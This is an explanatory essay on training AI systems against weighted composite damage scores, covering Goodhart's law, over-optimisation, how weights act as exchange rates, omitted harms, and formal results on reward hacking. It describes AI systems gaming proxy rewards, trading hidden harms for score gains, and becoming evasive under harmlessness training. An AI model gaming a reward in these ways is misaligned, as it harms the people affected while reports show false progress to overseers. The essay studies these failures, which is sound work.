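# Training AI on a weighted damage score: why the score can fall while welfare gets worse

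## What a damage score is, and what training on it means

A composite damage score is a weighted sum of several measured harms. It is meant to summarize how badly people fare in a single number, with lower being better. A hospital could compute one from deaths and infections, and a chatbot operator could compute one from insults, false medical claims and leaks of private data. If a developer trains an AI system to lower the score, the system may do so in ways that don't help people, or that hurt them. "Composite damage score" is a description, not an established term, and the people who build such scores give them various names.

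### The score and what it stands for

In symbols:

D(x) = w₁·d₁(x) + w₂·d₂(x) + … + wₙ·dₙ(x)

Here x is the thing being assessed, such as one answer from a chatbot or one year of a hospital's work. Each component dᵢ(x) is one measured harm, and n is the number of components. Each weight wᵢ sets how much one unit of the corresponding harm adds to the total.

Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, come close to the name as well as the thing. Their "composite harm score" covers answers that a language model gives to medical questions. Five other models or copies of models act as jurors and mark every answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, and the median of the five marks becomes the component. The weights run from 0.25 for informational harm (wrong or outdated facts, for example) down to 0.05 for epistemic harm, such as promoting pseudoscience. In one worked case the model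 diagnosed typhoid in a feverish 14-year-old just back from Indonesia. The jury's medians were 0.60 for informational harm, 0.20 each for psychological, autonomy, economic and epistemic harm, and zero for the other two, which gives

D = 0.25(0.60) + 0.15(0.20) + 0.15(0.20) + 0.10(0.20) + 0.05(0.20) = 0.24.

The informational mark alone was high enough for the framework to flag the answer as critical. But Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa concede that the flag may be a false alarm, because the symptoms match a textbook case of typhoid. A component is a measurement, so it can be wrong regardless of its weight.

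Damage scores get their weights in different ways. Experts set the weights in *No-Harm-Jury*, which recommends a formal study with ethicists and clinicians to check them. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark that grades clinical advice from AI systems, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. Those multipliers came from a search for values that kept the ranking of systems stable. Stability is a reasonable goal for a benchmark, but it isn't evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad for a patient as a mild one. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024), a tool for spotting harmful requests to language models, fitted its weights to data, adjusting them until the score best predicted the labels on 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts. Among the harmful actions, defamation got the largest weight, ahead of child harm and self-harm. I doubt anyone would defend that as a moral ranking, since the weights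 were chosen to reproduce the labels.

True welfare, W(x), is how well the people affected fare. Higher is better, so when a good damage score D falls, W rises. We have no way to measure W directly. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, observe that harm and causation are not easy to formalise in general, and that specifications for open-ended problems tend to differ substantially from what the designer meant. Even if we could measure each person's harm perfectly, we would still have to decide how to combine the measurements. A plain sum, as *Quantifying Harm* (2022) points out, assumes that a harm of 1 should count equally no matter who suffers it.

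D is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for W, the quantity that matters. To estimate W, researchers usually rely on a held-out measure, another indicator of welfare that they keep out of training and use only as a check. This measure is also a proxy, but training does not optimize it directly.

### Four uses of the same number

How much the difference between D and W matters depends on what people do with D.

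The mildest use of a damage score is to compute and publish it without changing the system. *No-Harm-Jury* mainly uses its composite this way, as a summary and to rank answers, and leaves the critical verdict to the largest single component. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, also reports a harmfulness score, from 0 to 4. Crowdworkers tried to bait a chatbot into harmful replies and rated their own success, and the researchers trained a model to predict those ratings. The researchers warned that different workers may grade differently. An error in a reported score misleads readers but does not alter the chatbot.

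A buyer who picks the chatbot with the lowest D out of fifteen will tend to get a good one, but also one whose score understates the damage it does. This error is limited because the buyer can only pick from systems that already exist. Designers can still be cautious about using a weighted score to compare finished systems. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether models give people advice they can carry out in their own circumstances, compares 15 models on a weighted overall score and deliberately leaves harm out of it. If harm were included in the average, a response's fluency could offset advice that is unsafe to follow.

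When the score is used as a reward, the list of candidates is no longer fixed. The developer trains the system to maximize −D, so outputs with lower damage scores earn higher rewards. Training generates thousands or millions of new outputs, scores them, and shifts the system towards whatever scored well. It can therefore find an odd kind of output that happens to get a low D and make it common, even if no existing product had produced it.

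The most direct use of D is as the training loss, the number that a learning algorithm adjusts the model to reduce. The algorithm calculates how D responds to each of the model's internal settings and adjusts them all to lower it. (*SafetyAnalyst* also minimises a loss built from its harmfulness score, but it does so by adjusting the score's weights to fit the labels, without changing any model's behaviour. Training on D changes the model's behaviour while the scoring formula stays fixed.) The order of these uses is only rough, because a long run with D as a reward may optimise the score more strongly than a few steps with D as a loss.

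### How training lowers a number

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers that we can write as θ. Let D(θ) be the average damage score of the outputs that the network produces with those parameters. Gradient descent starts from some θ and computes the gradient ∇D(θ), which lists how steeply D would change with a tiny change to each parameter. It then takes a small step downhill:

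θ_new = θ − η·∇D(θ)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Then it repeats, often a great many times. Because D is a weighted sum, and so long as the weights stay fixed, its gradient is one too: ∇D = w₁∇d₁ + … + wₙ∇dₙ. Each harm pulls on the parameters in proportion to its weight and to how readily the parameters can change it. W appears nowhere in the calculation. The method also needs an unbroken chain of slopes from parameters to output to score, which a neural network that predicts toxicity can supply and a count of hospital admissions ordinarily cannot.

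Reinforcement learning avoids that requirement. The system has a policy, a rule for choosing actions or outputs, and the algorithm samples some outputs, obtains a reward for each, and makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. Many such algorithms use gradients, but only of the policy's own probabilities, and they treat the reward as just a number. So −D can be the reward even when D includes a head count or a human inspector's verdict, provided that someone can compute it for each output or episode. However, the algorithm learns only from what it has tried, and it may need many tries.

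Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so developers often train a reward model to predict them. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher number, r. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy π to maximise

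average r − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from that of a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training, and β sets the penalty for moving. An AI judge can take the place of the human raters, and for some tasks fixed rules or tests supply the reward. In each case, Wang and colleagues argue, the evaluator compresses a rich set of aims into fewer dimensions, so that quite different behaviours can earn the same reward. A damage score has this property by construction: many combinations of harms add up to 0.24.

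### Goodhart's law

Central bankers ran into a version of the problem in the 1970s. They wanted to control inflation, so they set targets for something more manageable, the quantity of money. Each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate with the most stable past relationship to nominal incomes, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would explain some of that, but the British economist Charles Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets. This history comes from *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted without attribution on a blog about central banking. It is apparently Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry.

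Goodhart presented the idea at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the papers the following year, credits his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" with the first reference to Goodhart's law. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The first-person account describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis. The version most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article *'Improving ratings'*, about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

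Strathern's sentence is easier to remember, and it claims more. Goodhart was talking about a relationship between two quantities and said that it would *tend* to collapse under control. Strathern's version drops the second quantity and the hedge, and applies to any measure at all. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, suggest that later readings have widened the term to the point where its meaning may be ambiguous. Their own definition goes back to two quantities: a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. (They distinguish four types, by whether the cause is noise, extreme values, an intervention or another agent.)

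Goodhart's wording is more useful for a damage score because it points to the relationship that might break down. Suppose that, among the systems people examined before training, those with a low D tended to have a high W. That is the observed regularity, and training on D puts pressure on it. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, note that deep learning makes a measure the target by definition, because training means finding parameters that reduce a cost function. This is correct, and it shows that the risk is always present. It doesn't show how large the risk is for a given score, since trained networks can still be useful.

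Also, neither wording implies that people end up worse off. If the relationship between D and W merely breaks down, D stops being informative about W, but W might stay the same. For welfare to fall, the changes that lower D must also do harm.

### Over-optimisation

We can plot true welfare, W, and the proxy against the amount of training, reversing the proxy's sign (−D) so that up is better. In a successful run, −D rises more or less throughout. W also rises at first. For example, a chatbot that stops insulting its users has a lower score and happier users. Later W levels off, then falls while −D keeps rising. Over-optimisation is this last stretch, after W peaks. A developer who watches only D sees steady progress even while W is falling.

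Wang and colleagues attribute the usual shape to a change during training. Early on, a high proxy reward goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. Not every run will follow the chart's pattern. A run can stop before the peak, or W can flatten and never fall. If the weights are bad enough, the curves could diverge at the first step.

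*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) reports two measures of harmlessness that gave conflicting results. For three models, the predicted harmfulness score, on the same 0-to-4 scale, fell progressively during reinforcement learning. But crowdworkers' comparative ratings of harmlessness dropped at step 750, after a loss of helpfulness, because their instructions were to mark down evasive replies when both replies were harmless. This is not strictly over-optimisation of D, because the predicted score was an extra metric rather than the reward, and the workers' ratings are not W. Still, anyone looking only at the predicted score would have missed the evasiveness.

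For one small step of gradient descent we can write down the condition for trouble. The step changes the parameters by −η·∇D(θ). Treat W as a smooth function of the parameters as well, and to a first approximation W changes by

−η·∇W(θ)·∇D(θ).

A gradient step that lowers D raises people's welfare, W, if the inner product ∇W·∇D is negative, and reduces it if the product is positive. The algorithm computes or estimates ∇D at every step, but nobody knows ∇W, so we have to infer the sign from other evidence.

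## Weights and the trade-offs they permit

Even if a damage score measures every component exactly and omits no harm, training on it can still leave people worse off, because the weights determine how much of one harm can be traded for another. If the score gives distress too little weight, a system can lower the score by reducing another harm in a way that causes more distress than the reduction is worth.

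### From separate harms to one number

To build a composite score, designers choose the components, put them on a common scale, set the weights and then combine the results. Much of the practical advice comes from work on ranking countries, notably the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The choice of components affects the weights. Suppose a chatbot's score has one component for insults and another for hostile tone, and the two rise and fall together. Rudeness then has a weight of w₁ + w₂, even if the designer meant to count it only once. The usual fix is to drop one of the correlated components, but correlation alone can't show that two components measure the same thing. The OECD handbook gives the example of the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website. These had a correlation of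 0.88 in 2003, and the handbook leaves open whether they should get one weight or two.

Scaling comes next, because adding a count of deaths to a distress rating out of ten makes no sense. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest value in the data and divides by the range, so that every component runs from 0 to 1. Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Both methods change the weights, even though they look like routine data preparation.

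Across a group of hospitals, deaths might range from 0 to 5 a year and infections from 0 to 50. After min-max scaling, the designer gives each component a weight of 0.5. One death adds 0.5/5 = 0.1 to a hospital's score and one infection adds 0.5/50 = 0.01, so a death counts as much as ten infections. If a hospital with 20 deaths then joins the group, the range of deaths becomes 20. Both weights are still 0.5, but a death now adds only 0.5/20 = 0.025, as much as two and a half infections.

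In general, the effective weight of a component is wᵢ divided by the component's range, or by its standard deviation if the designer standardises. This dependence on spread matters more in training than in a published ranking, because training changes the data. If the developer keeps recomputing the standard deviations from the system's latest outputs, each unit of a harm adds less to the score as that harm varies more between outputs. Setting the scale before training and keeping it fixed prevents this.

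The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them. Most composite indicators use equal weights, which may only hide the lack of any basis for choosing others. Equal weights are also value judgements. If a score has five components for verbal harms and one for physical injury, all weighted equally, verbal harms make up five-sixths of the total weight.

### Weights as exchange rates

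Consider a score for a care home:

D = injuries + 0.1·distress

In D, preventing one injury offsets up to ten units of distress. Suppose a scheduling system learns to keep unsteady residents in their chairs, which prevents one injury but causes nine units of distress. D changes by −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, so training will favour the new schedule. If a unit of distress is really as bad as a fifth of an injury, true harm changes by −1 + 1.8 = +0.8, and the residents are worse off. Under the same assumption, any schedule that causes between five and ten units of distress for each injury prevented will improve the score while increasing true harm.

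In a weighted sum, a weight expresses a trade-off, as the OECD points out, although people usually think of it as a measure of importance. A surplus in one component can offset a deficit in another. A designer therefore has to ask how much distress to accept to prevent one injury. This is harder to answer than how important distress is, and it can expose weights that nobody would defend. Under the 1:8:24 weights of *First, do NOHARM*, for example, a system could avoid one severe harm, cause 23 mild ones, and still lower its score. Training on those weights would reward such swaps.

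A weighted sum also keeps the exchange rate between harms constant. The hundredth unit of distress adds as much to the score as the first, and one resident in despair can add the same amount as ten who are mildly annoyed.

### A compromise that no weighted sum will choose

Some problems with a weighted sum remain however carefully the designer sets the weights. Suppose a system can follow one of three policies, each with two harms: A causes (0, 10), B causes (10, 0) and C causes (6, 6). Let the first harm have weight w and the second 1 − w, with w anywhere from 0 to 1. The scores are

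A: 10(1 − w)  B: 10w  C: 6

For any w, the scores of A and B add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or less. C always scores 6, so no choice of w gives it the lowest score. On a graph with one harm on each axis, the straight line from A to B runs between C and the origin, and minimizing a weighted sum never selects a point in that position.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the numbers mean. If harm is additive and the two kinds are equally bad, the weighted sum correctly rules out C, which causes 12 units of harm against 10 for the others. But if a harm of 6 heals and a harm of 10 leaves someone disabled, most people would want C. Minimising the sum of squares selects C, because it scores 36 + 36 = 72 against 100 for the others. Minimising the largest component also selects C, because it scores 6 against 10.

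If the system can randomise, the developer must also decide whether to average the harms before or after taking the larger one. Following A on half of all days and B on the rest produces average harms of (5, 5), both lower than C's. Averaging each harm across days and then taking the larger average therefore favours this mixture. Taking the larger harm each day and then averaging favours C, because every day of the mixture includes a harm of 10.

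### What other ways of combining harms assume

Every method of aggregation has an assumption about when less of one harm makes up for more of another.

| Method | A (0, 10) | B (10, 0) | C (6, 6) | Chosen | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | 5 | 5 | 6 | A or B | One harm offsets another at a constant rate |
| Sum of squares | 100 | 100 | 72 | C | Extra harm costs more where harm is already high |
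| Largest component | 10 | 10 | 6 | C | Smaller harms cannot offset the largest |
| Geometric mean of harms | 0 | 0 | 6 | A or B | Eliminating one harm excuses any amount of the other |

The sum of squares still lets a decrease in one component offset an increase in another, at a rate that depends on their sizes. Using only the largest component as the score allows no offsetting, but it ignores the other components, so (6, 6) and (6, 0) get the same score.

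The geometric mean in the last row is easy to misuse. It multiplies the components and takes a root, and designers of indices often choose it because it penalises imbalance, which it does when the components are good things. If we replace each harm by 10 minus the harm, A and B get a geometric mean of 0 and C gets 4, so C ranks best. Applied directly to harms, the same formula gives a perfect score of 0 to any policy that eliminates one of them.

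The best-known index to have changed its aggregation method is the Human Development Index (HDI), the United Nations Development Programme's ranking of countries by life expectancy, schooling and income. Until 2010 the HDI was a simple average of its three components, which made them perfect substitutes. The 2010 edition used a geometric mean instead. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) showed that the change also greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and Ravallion expected most users not to realise this. The new index also valued extra schooling at many times its economic returns.

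L and Y are the longevity and income components, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In a simple average, a gain of 0.01 in L always offsets a loss of 0.01 in Y. In a geometric mean, a small gain in L offsets a loss in Y of about Y/L times that size. In a rich country with both components at 0.9, the trade is still one for one. In a poor country with L = 0.6 and Y = 0.2, it takes a gain of about 0.03 in longevity to offset a loss of 0.01 in income. The geometric mean is meant to discourage imbalance, but it gives an extra year of life less value relative to income where incomes are low.

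Francisco Rodríguez defended the HDI. According to Ravallion (2010) in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Rodríguez argued that the trade-offs were irrelevant to the index and that even calculating them was incorrect, but agreed that the old index was deficient because its trade-offs were constant. Ravallion found these positions hard to reconcile. Rodríguez's view has some appeal for a published table, since a government is unlikely to shorten its citizens' lives to improve its rank. It is much less persuasive for a training target, because the learning algorithm pushes the system toward whichever trade-offs improve the score.

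An index with better trade-offs can still produce worse rankings. Ravallion proposed an alternative to the HDI from a family of indices by Satya Chakravarty. Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, found that the Chakravarty indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but rank countries less sensibly. A designer who checks only the rankings or only the trade-offs could miss a serious fault.

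The OECD advises against both weighted sums and geometric means when no amount of one good should make up for the loss of another. It suggests non-compensatory methods instead. In their basic form, these rank the candidates on each component, ignore the size of the gaps between them, and look for the overall ranking that is the best compromise. The computation grows quickly with the number of candidates, so these methods are poorly suited to training runs that score thousands of outputs.

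Partial protection is also possible. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective for AI systems based on people's power to reach their goals, measured in bits. A person who can choose freely between two certain outcomes has one bit. Someone with W bits contributes −2^(−W) to the total, so losing the last bit lowers the total by 0.5. No gain by one other person who already has a bit can fully offset that loss, but gains by two others can. If each goes from one bit to three, the total rises by 0.75. The protection therefore weakens as more people benefit.

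### How wrong the weights have to be

Nobody will get the weights exactly right, so it is natural to ask how much error is safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict answer for reinforcement learning. They call two reward functions hackable if, among the policies under consideration, there is a pair π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

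where J₁ and J₂ are the average total rewards that a policy earns under each function, with later rewards discounted. One function can be the proxy and the other the true reward. Otherwise the two functions are unhackable, and improving a policy by the proxy can never make it worse in truth.

Their first theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states, a finite number of actions (at least two), and no unreachable states. Rewards must depend only on what happens at each step, not on earlier history. The set of policies must contain an open set, meaning some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. Under these conditions, two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial (neither gives every policy the same value) must be equivalent (both rank all the policies identically).

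The proof relies on J being linear in a policy's visit counts, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. If two linear functions don't increase in exactly the same direction, some direction raises one and lowers the other. An open set leaves room to move in that direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem using the gradients of J₁ and J₂, as a special case of a result that also covers errors in a system's model of its environment.

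Skalse and colleagues prove that the theorem holds even among good policies, meaning all those within any fixed distance of the best achievable reward, and among policies that are nearly deterministic.

A weighted damage score can fall while true harm rises even if the weights are only slightly wrong. Suppose an injury has weight 1 and the true weight on distress is 0.11, but the designer chose 0.10. A schedule that prevents one injury and causes 9.5 units of distress lowers the score D by 0.05 but raises true harm by 0.045. If the system can vary injuries and distress independently, then for any error in the ratio of the weights, however small, there are two policies where the one with the lower score does more harm.

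But the theorem gives no size for the loss, and here the loss is less than a twentieth of an injury. If the weights are the only thing wrong, simple algebra supplies a limit. Write T = Σvᵢdᵢ for true harm, with the correct weights vᵢ, and put both T and D in units of injuries. Then any change in policy satisfies

ΔT = ΔD + Σ(vᵢ − wᵢ)·Δdᵢ

When D falls, the first term is negative. The second is at most Σ|vᵢ − wᵢ|·Rᵢ, where Rᵢ is how much component i can vary. If the weight on distress is off by 0.01 and distress can vary by 100 units, the residents can lose at most the equivalent of one injury, however long the training lasts. A wide range or a large error would allow a much bigger loss, and so would a harm that the score omits or mismeasures.

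With a finite set of policies, the weights can be further off without reversing the true order. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy that gives each room a value of 1 is wrong, but it never reverses the true order among the eight possible choices of rooms. If the kitchen's true value is 3, the same proxy does reverse it. The proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together (2) above the kitchen alone (1), but their true values are 2.5 and 3.

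The first case is no longer safe if randomising is allowed. Cleaning the attic every day and the bedroom one day in five, at random, averages 1.2 a day on the proxy reward and 1.3 on the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen scores lower on the proxy, at 1, but higher on the true reward, at 2.

Their second theorem is that every reward function on a finite set of policies forms an unhackable pair with at least one non-trivial reward function that is not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but the designer may still have picked an unsafe one.

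There are good reasons not to read too much into the first theorem. Hackability requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, and training may never come near it. As Skalse and colleagues put it themselves, hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and their definition is arguably too strict. It even counts cases where the proxy undervalues some wonderful policy that the system would never have found: a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) is blunter and calls the definition "clearly too restrictive", since a proxy would have to match the true reward up to scaling. (That is so for policy sets with an open subset, though not for finite ones.)

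The theorem may also not apply to large language models, for a technical reason. A model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are texts it might have to continue, so the policies it can represent form something like a thin sheet in the space of all policies, with no open set inside. Skalse and colleagues have no general result for infinite sets of this kind. The wrong weights can still cause harm, because a single available trade at a bad exchange rate is enough.

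### Composites that developers have used in training

OpenAI's rule-based rewards are a well-documented example from an earlier generation of chatbots. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used them since the launch of GPT-4. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, explain the construction. They break a policy on unsafe requests into propositions that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental". A second language model grades the answer, and its probability of replying "yes" to each proposition becomes a feature φᵢ. Further features give the probability that the answer belongs to a broad class, from ideal to disallowed. The total reward is

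R_total = R_rm + Σwᵢφᵢ

where R_rm comes from a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness alone. There are between 18 and 23 features, depending on whether the right response is to comply, refuse firmly or refuse with sympathy.

The researchers fit the weights to rankings. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, they generate a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and an answer with the forbidden content, and the policy determines the order. For each pair of answers they minimise

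max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. The weights therefore reflect what it takes to get the order right on these examples, given this particular reward model. They aren't estimates of how much harm a bad answer does. A different reward model, with scores on a wider scale, would need different weights to produce the same behaviour.

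Mu and colleagues also tried weights set by hand: 1 for an ideal answer, 1/3 for an acceptable one with stylistic flaws, −1/3 for an unacceptable or illogical one, and −1 for disallowed content. With these weights, only 2.9% of answers to requests that called for a firm refusal were ideal. Multiplying all the weights by ten raised this to 67.5%. This kept the trade-offs among the rules the same and changed only how much the rules counted relative to R_rm.

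The headline result also hides a trade-off. In human evaluations of the largest models, 97.3% of answers from the model trained with rules were free of unsafe content, and it complied with 97.0% of the safe requests. The figures for a model trained on human safety data were 100% and 84.7%. Mu and colleagues combine the two percentages into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 97.1 for the rule-trained model and 91.7 for the other. The rule-trained model is 12.3 points better on safe requests but 2.7 points worse on unsafe content, so anyone who thinks a point of unsafe content is worse than about four and a half points of needless refusal would rank the other model higher.

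ENCORE sets its weights by the reliability of the ratings. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a language model rate answers against ten safety rules and calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings, a measure of how evenly they spread over the possible scores. Rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the answer that humans preferred, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.96 depending on the dataset. So they give rule k the weight

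wₖ = e^(−Hₖ/τ) / Σⱼe^(−Hⱼ/τ)

where Hₖ is the entropy and τ, normally 2, controls how sharply the weights differ. A rule with one unit less entropy than another gets about 1.65 times the weight.

The resulting reward model picked the preferred answer 88.5% of the time on a set of safety tests, versus 85.5% with uniform weights. Li and colleagues tested only how well the model ranks pairs of answers. They did not train a chatbot on the reward, so the result doesn't show what a system would do to raise it.

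The formula also gives the largest weight to a rule under which every answer gets the same rating, because those ratings have zero entropy, even though they don't distinguish between answers. A serious harm that graders find hard to judge will tend to get a small weight because their ratings are scattered. The OECD handbook warns of a similar problem in country rankings, where weighting by statistical quality favours what is easy to measure.

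Rubric-based rewards, which spread in 2025 and 2026, carry the construction over to individual prompts. For each prompt, an expert or a language model writes a list of criteria and gives each a number of points, with negative points for faults. A grading model decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is usually the points earned divided by the maximum available:

R = Σpⱼcⱼ / Σ(positive pⱼ)

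where pⱼ is the number of points for criterion j and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

This is again a weighted sum, so merits can offset faults. If a medical answer loses five points for recommending a dangerous dose, it can regain them through five one-point merits, such as a clear layout and a polite tone. Dividing by the total positive points also rescales the weights from one prompt to the next. The dangerous dose removes half of the available reward under a rubric with 10 positive points, but only a tenth under one with 50, so a more detailed rubric penalises the same mistake less. Alternatively, the developer can show the grading model the whole rubric and ask for a single overall mark. The trade-offs then depend on the grader's judgement, and the developer can discover them only by testing how the mark changes from one answer to another.

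## Harms the score leaves out

A damage score can leave out a harm even if its weights on everything it counts are correct. In a weighted sum, leaving out a harm is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the error in its weight is as large as its true weight. Training on the score then adds no penalty for making that harm worse.

### A ward that doesn't count lost mobility

Take an invented hospital ward whose staff have nine units of effort to split among three harms: falls, pressure sores, and loss of mobility in patients who spend too long in bed. Each harm equals 12/(1 + effort). It is 12 when nobody works on it, and each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before. The three harms matter equally, but the ward's damage score adds up only falls and sores. A scheduling system that learns to lower the score might take the ward through four stages:

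| Effort on falls, sores, mobility | Damage score | True harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 8.00 | 12.00 |
| 3.5, 3.5, 2 | 5.33 | 9.33 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 4.80 | 10.80 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.36 | 16.36 |

At the start, three of the nine units of effort are idle. The system puts them into falls and sores, and true harm drops along with the score because the extra work takes nothing from mobility. After that, any more effort on falls and sores must come from mobility. At that point, (3.5, 3.5, 2), moving a little effort from mobility to falls reduces falls at a rate of 12/4.5² ≈ 0.59 per unit but increases lost mobility at a rate of 12/3² ≈ 1.33, so true harm starts rising at once. In the last stage the score improves by only 0.44, while lost mobility doubles from 6 to 12.

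True harm can fall at first even when no effort is idle. A ward starting at (2, 2, 5) would have a true harm of 10. Moving effort away from mobility would reduce true harm until the ward reached (3, 3, 3), where it is 9, the lowest possible with nine units. But the score at (3, 3, 3) is 6, which is worse than at the last three stages in the table, so a system trained on the score would keep moving effort away from mobility.

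### Why an uncounted attribute falls to its minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general version of the ward example. It describes the state of the world by L attributes that people value. (A harm fits if we reverse its sign.) People's utility, U, is continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and a cost function, C, limits the attributes jointly, so that a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. The AI system receives a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and raises the proxy step by step towards its highest feasible value.

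Their first theorem assumes that the proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it counts. It shows that if the process settles at some state, every uncounted attribute is at its minimum there.

To prove this, suppose the system has settled but one uncounted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would leave the proxy unchanged, because the proxy doesn't depend on it, but would create slack in the constraint. That slack would allow a small increase in a counted attribute. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy value, so the system had not reached the maximum.

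This is why optimisation takes the ward all the way to (4.5, 4.5, 0). Changing the weights on falls and sores would alter the split between them, but mobility would still get nothing. The argument only holds if the uncounted attribute uses up something that a counted one could use. Some harms don't compete in this way. A chatbot can leave both an insult and a private address out of the same answer, and putting the insult back wouldn't make the address easier to protect.

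The first theorem doesn't show that the outcome is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that it may even be optimal. To show that it is bad, they add a compactness condition, which requires the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u to be compact for every utility level u. A set of points is compact if it includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable. Diminishing returns tend to produce this, because further gains in one attribute eventually stop being worth the losses in the others.

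The second theorem is that compactness holds if and only if optimising the proxy can push utility as low as you like, provided an uncounted attribute can fall far enough. More exactly, for any proxy of this kind, any uncounted attribute and any utility level u, there is a threshold B such that if the attribute's lowest possible value is below B, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or less.

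Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its four attributes are ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers count only revenue and engagement. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. It eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the designers count.

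That loss depends on the starting point, which in the example is high in diversity and well-being. Suppose that no attribute can go below zero and the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement. Full optimisation then raises each of these to √50 ≈ 7.07, for a utility of about 14.1. Users who started at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a utility of 16, end up worse off. Users who started at (2, 2, 4, 4), with a utility of 12, end up better off, but (5, 5, 5, 5) was also feasible and would have given them a utility of 20.

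### When people end up worse off than they started

The second theorem therefore leaves a gap, and this is the first of Neth's two objections in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 paper forthcoming in a philosophy journal. Optimisation is harmful if the lower bound on the attributes is low enough, but the actual bound may not be that low. In Neth's example, true utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Neither attribute can be negative, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness leads to roughly (4.25, 0). Compactness holds wherever people start, but those who started at (3, 3) drop from a utility of 6 to 4.25, while those who started at (2, 2) go up from 4 to 4.25.

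A floor can also protect the patients in the ward. If the hospital guarantees one unit of effort for mobility, full optimisation stops at (4, 4, 1), where true harm is 10.8 and the patients are better off than at the start. They would end up worse off only if the guarantee were below about 0.63 units.

The second objection is that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If U can never fall below some value u, every state meets the requirement U(s) ≥ u, which leaves only the constraint C(s) ≤ 0. The set of states that satisfy it extends without end towards worse attributes, because the definition leaves out the attributes' own lower bounds. Neth shows this by applying σ, the function in the Bradley–Terry model, to x + y, which keeps utility between 0 and 1. States keep the same ranking and the proxy leads to the same corner, so people lose in the same way as before,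 yet compactness now fails. This matters for damage scores because a ward has finitely many patients and there is arguably a limit to how badly each can fare, so utility may have a lower limit there too.

Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one uncounted attribute is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some uncounted attribute is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state where that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the start.

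Together with the first theorem, Minimal Balance implies that fully optimising the proxy will not reach the best feasible state, though the result could still be better than the starting point. Any case that satisfies Actual Balance also satisfies Minimal Balance, but only Actual Balance implies that people end up worse off than they began.

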